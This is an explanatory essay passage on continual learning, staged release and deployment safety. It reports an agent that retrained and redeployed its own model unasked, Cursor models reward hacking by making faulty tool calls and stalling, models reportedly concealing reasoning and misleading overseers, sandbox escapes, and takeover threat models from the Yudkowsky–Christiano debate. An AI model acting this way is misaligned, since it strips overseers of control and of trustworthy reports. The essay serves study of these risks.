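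The results for tools are harder to interpret as evidence of change. Agents wrote a small program for one task and reused it in a riskier one. Across eight models, 65.5% of the cases were unsafe, either because the program had a security hole or because the agent used it carelessly. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model refused to adopt the software only 7.28% of the time, although a prompt to check for safety raised this to 69.0%. These failures are serious, but there is no earlier, safer version to compare them with. A frozen model that wrote the same program for a single use might have left the same security hole, but an agent that saves its tools will use the faulty program again.

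### An agent that replaced its own model

In those experiments, the researchers had set up a process for changing each agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a case where nobody had asked for such a process. The security firm ran two copies of a model with downloadable weights, both loaded from the same file. One copy powered an application that translated plain English into an invented query language, and the other powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

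The application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent to make it handle the queries correctly, but did not mention training. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, trained it further and put the new version into service, where it powered the application and all future copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the project hinted at it, although they were less reliable at carrying it out. A human engineer might well suggest the same thing, but would normally need someone's approval to replace a model that other services depend on. Here the agent had been given a goal with no limits on the method.

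Side effects of the training were hard to see. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that Irregular had planted six made-up private details in the training material, and the updated model could reproduce three without access to the source. In another test, Irregular taught the model to refuse questions about invented companies, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent's training removed the refusal for everyone who used the model.

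Irregular built this environment to see whether the behaviour could occur when the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. The experiment doesn't show how common such set-ups are, but it does make the remedy fairly obvious. An agent that can edit an application shouldn't automatically be allowed to replace the model, and whoever allows it should have the new model tested like any other release. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate steps even if nobody has approved combining them.

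### Learning from users in public

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a system that users corrupted. The company put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company had stress-tested the bot but overlooked a vulnerability, which a coordinated attack exploited. Many of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to say. Microsoft never published a full technical explanation, so it isn't clear how much Tay learned, or whether its weights changed. A bot with frozen weights and the same feature could have posted many of the same messages, so Tay is weaker evidence about continual learning than its reputation suggests.

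Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, provides a much better documented case. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains how it trains the model on what users do with the suggestions. As an illustration, it gives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

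$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of being right. This training needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

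In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor said it could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. At that rate of release, a thousand updates would take about seven months.

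Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking. In the first case, training discarded any attempt in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make faulty calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting faulty calls as failures. In the second, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

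Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when users are real rather than simulated, because real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't, so each hack becomes a bug report. This is convincing for failures that users can see, but it doesn't apply to the booking agent that Williams and colleagues trained, whose simulated users were happy because they didn't know the booking had failed. A programmer may likewise accept code with a security hole and keep it for months, and the reward will count that as a success.

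Composer is also not quite a continual learner by the strict definition. Cursor trains a new version, tests it and then releases it with fixed weights, which is the standard sequence at very high speed. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases by a developer from continual learning for this reason. The distinction matters for safety because Cursor can refuse each update before releasing it.

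### Which training comes last

Companies usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and follow rules after it has acquired most of its knowledge from a huge collection of text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that this order gives safety training a *last-mover advantage*, because it can correct bad habits from earlier training and no later training undoes the correction. If a model continues to learn at work, that learning comes after safety training and could undo it.

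Developers choose safety training examples carefully, but nobody selects a model's daily tasks to make it honest. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time. An agent that reflects on conflicts between its goals might also save its conclusions, which today disappear when the conversation ends. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusions can spread to the others.

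Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's original training data also becomes less useful, since the model can learn it later. Filtering what the model learns in use is harder than filtering a training set, because an attacker can supply the knowledge in pieces that each look innocent. A 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, makes the broader point that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single model that doesn't change.

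How much of this happens depends on how the learning works. According to the post itself, the risks are much smaller if people can read the updates and there are limits on how far the updates can take the model from the tested version. An agent that keeps its lessons in a text file fits this description fairly well. An overseer can look for a rule such as "refunds earn good ratings" and delete it, and testers can clear the whole file to get back the agent they tested.

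To update weights, developers can collect experience over a day or a month, train a copy of the model on it, finish with some safety training, and test the result before releasing it. Safety training would then come last again, at least until the next batch. The post also suggests withholding an update until a monitor has approved the behaviour the update would reinforce. Developers can improve an agent's instructions and tools with the same care. In *ActiveSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this entirely before deployment, using one set of tasks for learning, another to check that a change hasn't made something else worse, and a third for the final test.

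Batching seems a strong reply to the claim that continual learning must escape testing, but updates are worth less when they are delayed to leave time for tests. Completing 3,000 test tasks without a failure only limits a new version's failure rate to about one in a thousand. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, so that rate would allow 400,000 failures a day.

Competition may also push developers towards learning without such limits. According to the post, companies will probably be reluctant to sell agents whose weights can change without limit, and are more likely to use them internally and sell tested snapshots. But if developers of freely available models release agents with unlimited learning, and those agents prove much more capable, the others may follow. The post also mentions two benefits: a memory in plain language gives overseers something new to inspect,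 and a model that learns quickly can also learn quickly from a correction.

### Testing where a system may go

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can retest every user's copy after every update, so they propose testing a sample of possible histories. In a *trajectory elicitation sandbox*, copies of the system go through long series of sessions with scripted tasks, simulated users or tasks that the system chooses for itself. At intervals, the testers switch learning off so that the system can't learn from the tests, run the usual tests and switch learning on again. The repeated tests show how the system's behaviour changes over time. The simulated customer service that Shao and colleagues ran for 100 rounds is a small example. It also shows the main difficulty, which is that problems can appear late, as a test that stopped at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

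The developers can then train a *predictive monitor* on the histories, which uses the system's current state and next few inputs to forecast its behaviour. If the forecast for a user's copy looks bad, the developers can step in before the copy does harm.

Forecasting works only if small differences in the starting state have small effects. Suppose two copies of a system differ by one part in a thousand, and each session doubles the difference. After ten sessions, one copy no longer predicts the other. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions. Weather forecasts have this problem, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think it plausible that learning systems do too.

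A system may also have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that are hard to leave once it gets near them. The refund rule could be one, because each refund earns another good rating. If testers run 300 realistic simulated histories and all of them end well, up to 1% of real histories could still end badly, or 10,000 people in a million users.

A single bad history can show that either problem exists, but no number of good ones can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to test. With a *contractive* update rule, differences shrink after each update, much as retraining converges when each round halves the error. But old experience also fades, including a correction that a user made six months ago. Another option is a *circuit-breaker* that pauses learning or restores an earlier state when the monitor can no longer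 predict what will happen.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing filters on a model's output may miss whatever the system picks up after release, because developers tune them to the released version. This seems right, but their own proposal is still largely untested. The one working monitor they cite predicts changes within a session, where the state is comparatively easy to see. Chaos and hidden attractors may also be rare in real systems, and nobody has yet measured how common they are.

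### Drift limits, logs and change plans

The Oxford post suggests *drift limits*, which let a system change by some measured amount before it needs another evaluation. Choosing what to measure is difficult. The distance between the old and new weights is easy to compute, but a small change in the weights can make the system answer requests it used to refuse, while a large one may have no important effect. Developers can instead give every version the same set of questions and compare the answers.

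Operators should compare each version with the one they originally tested. Suppose the refusal rate for harmful requests may not fall by more than half a percentage point from one version to the next. Twenty updates can each obey this rule while the rate falls by ten points in total. Ofria's successful repair for his digital organisms caught this kind of gradual change by comparing each organism with its ancestors.

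*Update logs* record what the system learned and when. If a fault turns up in version 1,000 and the developers have kept every version, they can test version 500, then 250 or 750, and find the update that introduced it in about ten tests. This works if a single update caused the fault and it persisted in every later version. If refusals have declined a little with every update, no single update is responsible, and rolling back to undo the harm also means losing months of useful learning.

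Another hope in the post is that researchers will be able to check a model's internal mechanisms directly. If they had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check those features after every update instead of sampling from an endless supply of possible questions. However, according to the post, the methods for finding such features mostly assume a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature while the model learns.

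Regulators have so far relied mainly on approving changes in advance. A US law of December 2022 allows medical device makers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. Under the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance for devices that use AI, from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

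For example, a company that sells software to detect eye disease might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new cameras. The protocol could specify where the images will come from and require the company to keep using the old version unless the new one finds at least 90% of cases in a separate set of patients. The guidance allows automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

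The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses whether people should get credit. If a provider substantially modifies such a system, the system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A bank whose predictions make borrowers pay later would have to deal with that feedback loop.

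These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

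Both the American and the European approach suit a system whose maker can say in advance what it will learn. The eye software will still detect the same diseases after retraining, and the company can measure whether it does so well enough. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose agent that learns whatever its users teach it. A plan that allowed the agent to "improve at its tasks" would cover almost any change, including the one Irregular's agent made to its own model.

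## Irreversible failure and the argument that deployment is a separate problem

A company that retrains its eye-disease software under an approved plan can restore the old version if the new one misses too many cases. It can't restore the sight of a patient whose disease went undetected in the meantime. The case for treating deployment as a separate safety problem depends heavily on losses like this, which remain after engineers have repaired the software. It has five premises:

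1. People have made optimisation safe mainly by containing, seeing and repairing its failures before anyone relies on the result.
2. Many valuable uses need contact with the world or continued learning.
3. Contact and continued learning bring failures that closed settings do not show.
4. Nobody can foresee all of these failures.
5. Some of them cannot be undone.

The conclusion is that methods built for closed settings are not enough for such uses.

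The conclusion follows only if some failures are both unforeseen and permanent, which the argument has not yet shown. If every unforeseen failure were easy to repair, engineers could prevent the permanent failures, which they would already know about, and fix the others as they came up.

### Whether the line is in the right place

The first premise is roughly right historically, but it gives closed testing too much credit. Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one case, so doctors will probably discover the danger after the drug goes on sale. Aviation has also learned a great deal from crashes. Closed tests mainly catch common failures, and people have found and fixed many of the rare ones after deployment.

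A more damaging objection is that a capable system may already be dangerous during training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, nobody had deployed the OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September 2026. OpenAI had accepted the general point a year earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. "Critical" models, which could open up new routes, also need safeguards during development.

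This objection defeats versions of the argument in which the danger begins at release, but not versions in which it begins when outputs first have real consequences. By the second standard, a training run with live web access is already a deployment, odd as that sounds, and developers can't tell from a release date when the danger began.

There may be no sharp line between training and deployment, since they differ by degree in several ways. But a small difference can still decide whether a failure is recoverable. For example, a robot that needs one metre to stop will avoid a wall 1.1 metres away but hit one 0.9 metres away. Although the objection doesn't affect the conclusion, it defeats the claim that deployment is a wholly different kind of activity, and it suggests that a single rule for everything called "deployment" is a mistake.

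The second premise is weaker for learning than for use. Google used a simulator to find its rule for assigning jobs to machines. Models that search the web seemed to need practice on the live web, but OpenAI changed its approach after the escapes of 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible course for now is to train frontier models, the most capable ones, with no live internet access. If those models turn out to be as useful as their predecessors, live contact during training was convenient but not necessary. The models still need live contact when they are used. An agent that handles email must be able to send it, and OpenAI's own staff give the models access to the internet, Slack and the company's code.

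### Distribution shift and foresight

Many cases that fit the third premise, such as the robot that washes a pet with soap, are examples of distribution shift, which machine-learning researchers have studied for decades. In these cases, the system meets different situations after deployment. But mistakes can also become more harmful when the situations stay the same. Suppose a simulator reproduces an office perfectly, and the robot injures a simulated visitor once in 100,000 runs. After each injury, the simulator can be reset. In a thousand real offices with ten runs a day each, the same robot would injure a person about every ten days.

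The usual corrections for distribution shift also require a fixed set of new situations. A bank whose predictions change how late people pay has no fixed set, because the situations change whenever the bank retrains its model. The objection therefore limits the premise to cases where the only trouble is a stable set of unfamiliar situations. In those cases deployment is a data problem, and better data may solve it, but feedback loops and systems that change themselves need more than better data.

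The fourth premise is hard to deny. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger TheZvi argues that no test team, however skilled, can bring out everything in a model that people on the internet will find after its release. He says developers therefore have to extrapolate from their test results, and should set their thresholds on the assumption that other people will get more out of the model than they did.

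Engineers can also prevent some failures without foreseeing them. The water tank's shield works because engineers have specified the bad outcome and can calculate how fast the tank fills. The lack of foresight is therefore most serious where engineers can neither specify the bad outcome nor calculate how fast it is approaching, and have to rely on noticing a surprise in time.

### How reversible a failure is

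Staged release, monitoring and rollback exist to deal with surprises, and they are the best practical reply to the whole argument. How well they work depends on the time $T_d$ that people take to detect a failure, the time $T_s$ they then take to stop it, and the harm $H$ done meanwhile that nobody can repair. If irreparable harm accumulates at a steady rate $h$, then

$$H = h\,(T_d + T_s).$$

The smaller $H$ is, the more reversible the failure. The formula suits harm that builds up over days, but in a collision nearly all the harm happens at once, so a quick response can only prevent the next collision.

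| Failure | Time to detect | Time to stop | What nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Two to three days | About two days | Choices that users made with its encouragement |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Seconds, which was too late | Within a day for the test fleet | A death |
| Leaked LLaMA weights, 2023 | Days | No known way to stop it | Whatever people do with the copies |

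The chatbot update is the most favourable case for rollback, because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled every server that ran the new one. But restoring the old software could not undo the harm to anyone who had stopped taking medication because the chatbot approved, and nobody knows how many people made such choices.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left, then waited one second before braking because Uber had added a delay to reduce false alarms.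 Uber suspended its road tests within a day, but this could not reverse Herzberg's death. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, so the failure was both unforeseen and permanent, which is the kind of failure that the argument for treating deployment as a separate problem relies on.

The third case began in February 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the files for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove them but could not delete the copies on private computers. Because Meta could not stop the copies, the harm depends entirely on the rate $h$, which seems to have been low for a model of that ability. A developer who releases a much more capable model's weights is relying on $h$ staying low permanently, even after other people have trained the model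 to stop refusing harmful requests.

OpenAI's framework uses a similar idea of reversibility. One of its five criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. People would have no time to respond to instantaneous harm and could not repair irremediable harm.

### What staged release can do

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 million uses a day and fails badly once in a million uses, and users report one failure in ten. With a full release, there are 100 failures a day, and the first report arrives after about two and a half hours. With an initial release to 1% of users, there is one failure a day, and the first report takes about ten days. An average of ten failures occur by the first report in both cases, because the smaller release delays the evidence as much as it slows the harm.

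Staged release reduces the number of failures after the report arrives. If the company needs two days to confirm the problem and withdraw the model, there will be 200 further failures with the full release and two with the small one, bringing the totals to about 210 and 12. That's an excellent result if each failure is an embarrassing answer, but if each one is a death, twelve people still die in the small release. If the company ends the small release after a week, there is also a 50% chance that it will have received no report and will release the model to everyone.

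Monitoring can shorten the wait for a report. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's targets from August, which apply to training and testing with tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI could stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a command.

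If a thousand agents each act once every ten seconds, they take about 3,500 actions in 35 seconds, but 360,000 in the hour that the alert and the decision may take. Most of the delay is now in noticing a problem and deciding what to do. The 30-minute target excludes any time before the monitors find something suspicious. The automatic stop can also fail, as it did in the September escape.

With these methods, the argument no longer holds for failures that are slow, visible and repairable, as most software failures probably are. It still holds, though more narrowly, for harm that is hidden, immediate or impossible to undo. A release of any size is too risky if even one failure would be unacceptable.

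### The first dangerous attempt

In the catastrophic version of the argument, the irreparable harm is everyone's death. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this version in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. He sets a low standard for calling a system *aligned*, meaning that its makers could live with its goals. He would accept a system that does some enormous and useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

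He supposes that an unaligned system above some level of ability could kill everyone. Developers can learn from their mistakes with systems below that level, but nobody would be left to learn from the first serious mistake above it. Alignment methods therefore have to work on what he calls the "first critical try".

Rehearsal doesn't solve this, in his view, because developers train a system by letting it act and correcting what it does. They can't let a system kill its operators and then mark this as wrong. They have to correct it while it is too weak to be dangerous, and hope the results carry over to a much stronger system. Some problems may also appear only in the stronger system. A weak system has no realistic chance of deceiving its overseers and taking over, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it had that chance. Developers could try to provoke such problems early,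 but they would have to guess what the problems are, and a solution to the laboratory version might fail on the real one.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people can wait, because he expects that two years after one developer has a system capable of destroying the world, five others will have one too. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and he thinks that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right.

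Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a gap between "before", when an AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it can. One of their comparisons is with space probes, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach after launch. Probes often work, partly because engineers learned from the ones that failed, but nobody could learn from the failure of an AI that killed everyone.

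### Gradual and informative failures

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI systems could deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He denies that developers can learn nothing important before then, and accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He argues that researchers can reproduce alignment failures on a small scale and test ways to fix them. They can also study the deception that worries Yudkowsky by building weaker systems that deceive. If they solve deception, they can go on to study the problems that come after it, and if they don't, those problems hardly matter.

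Christiano also sees no reason for one enormous leap from safe training to dangerous use. Developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow, so each step is small. He doubts that a system could hide great ability until it was ready to attack, because training rewards impressive results and so selects against systems that hold back. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, other AIs will have done less impressive but still remarkable things, perhaps including a lot of useful alignment research.

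In most fields, when a product doesn't work, its makers have to find out why. But Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He argues that this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book published that year in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the claim of a single chance depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. If abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from systems that are nearly as strong as the dangerous ones. The philosopher William MacAskill raised much the same objection in his review the same year.

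Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump, because even with slow progress, some system will be the first that could win a conflict with humanity. Christiano had already granted this, so the two sides disagree about how closely the last test beforehand resembles the real attempt.

Small steps don't automatically reduce the total risk. Suppose that developers build ten successive models above the dangerous level, each with a 1% chance of a fatal failure that its predecessors didn't reveal. The total risk is about 10%. If they take steps half as large, they need twenty models. If that only halves the risk of each model, the total stays about the same. If it cuts the risk of each to a quarter, because each model is a better guide to the next, the total falls to about 5%. The case for gradual progress depends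 on the risk per model falling faster than the step size, and nobody has data from systems above the dangerous level to show whether it does.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that gradual, predictable improvement could still end in a jump to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) once systems can do research by themselves. Developers who want AI to help with safety would have to stop at a system that can do research but is not yet much more competent than people, which may be difficult.

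The events of 2026 partly supported both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. The break-ins by AI agents did limited damage, became known, and led to changes at several companies, which is roughly what Christiano's view predicts. But a model escaped again after the first repairs, and Yudkowsky had warned that a problem may recur after its first patch. According to TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests of honesty and of asking permission before going beyond a task. A small increase in ability had made the model behave worse, but the tests detected this before release.

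Failures might also become less informative. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving their overseers misleading explanations. The sources are unnamed and the evidence isn't public. If the sources are right, developers could detect fewer failures just as the failures became more dangerous.

Safeguards can have a similar effect. If a safeguard prevents small failures without removing their cause, the first failure that anyone notices may come from a more powerful system and do more harm. People might then have been better off without the safeguard, but only if a serious failure was coming anyway and the small ones would have led to a lasting repair. Developers can largely avoid this problem by studying near misses. When a sandbox blocks an attempted escape, they can learn from its log most of what they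 would have learned from a successful escape, without the damage.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a *safety case*, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases.

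A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally a training run continues until someone finds a reason to stop it, but under this proposal it stops unless someone can show good reason to continue. The documentation has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors would notice trouble. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives more of the procedure:

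- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new vulnerability might invalidate the case, the company puts into effect a plan to pause every affected run.

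By proposing this, OpenAI accepted that harm can begin before release, so it can no longer assume that training is contained, as the first premise describes. It also accepted that nobody can foresee every failure. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The dissenting report is a sensible response, although its writer and everyone who can veto the run work for the company conducting it.

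The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. In November, OpenAI described three stages (research, use by its own staff, and release outside the company), with a safety review before each transition. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, which is one way to collect near misses on purpose. TheZvi thought the September proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but did not know whether it would be enough.

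### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Anthropic would do.

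Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and has built restricted computing clusters that make its models' weights harder to steal.

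The security work is based on the fifth premise, that some failures can't be undone. Anthropic couldn't recall stolen weights, just as Meta couldn't recall LLaMA. The timing of the delay fits the fourth premise, because a company that expected to foresee its failures, or to repair them all afterwards, would have little reason to accept a six-week delay when nothing had yet gone wrong. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

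Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Without the wait, a new model could immediately start shaping its successor and pass on a fault before anyone had looked for it. The wait reflects the third premise, that continued improvement can lead to failures which earlier tests don't show, and gives the company some time to detect them.

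Fourteen days is a short wait. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that Amodei himself recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If a fault appears at random, on average once every 60 days of use, it has a 21% chance of appearing within 14 days, compared with 63% within 60 days and 78% within 90. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

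Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but detailed blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides what counts as safety work, and the same experiment could easily serve both safety and capability. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay in a stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

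Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, and wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes people can build it safely. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains that belief, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. The second omission matters most to anyone who accepts the first-attempt argument, because Anthropic would have to make that discovery before the failure.

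OpenAI proposed thresholds of its own on the same day. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which keeps the time to detect a failure short. OpenAI suggests comparing models using several evaluations together with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it is an imperfect proxy for how dangerous a model is, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text.
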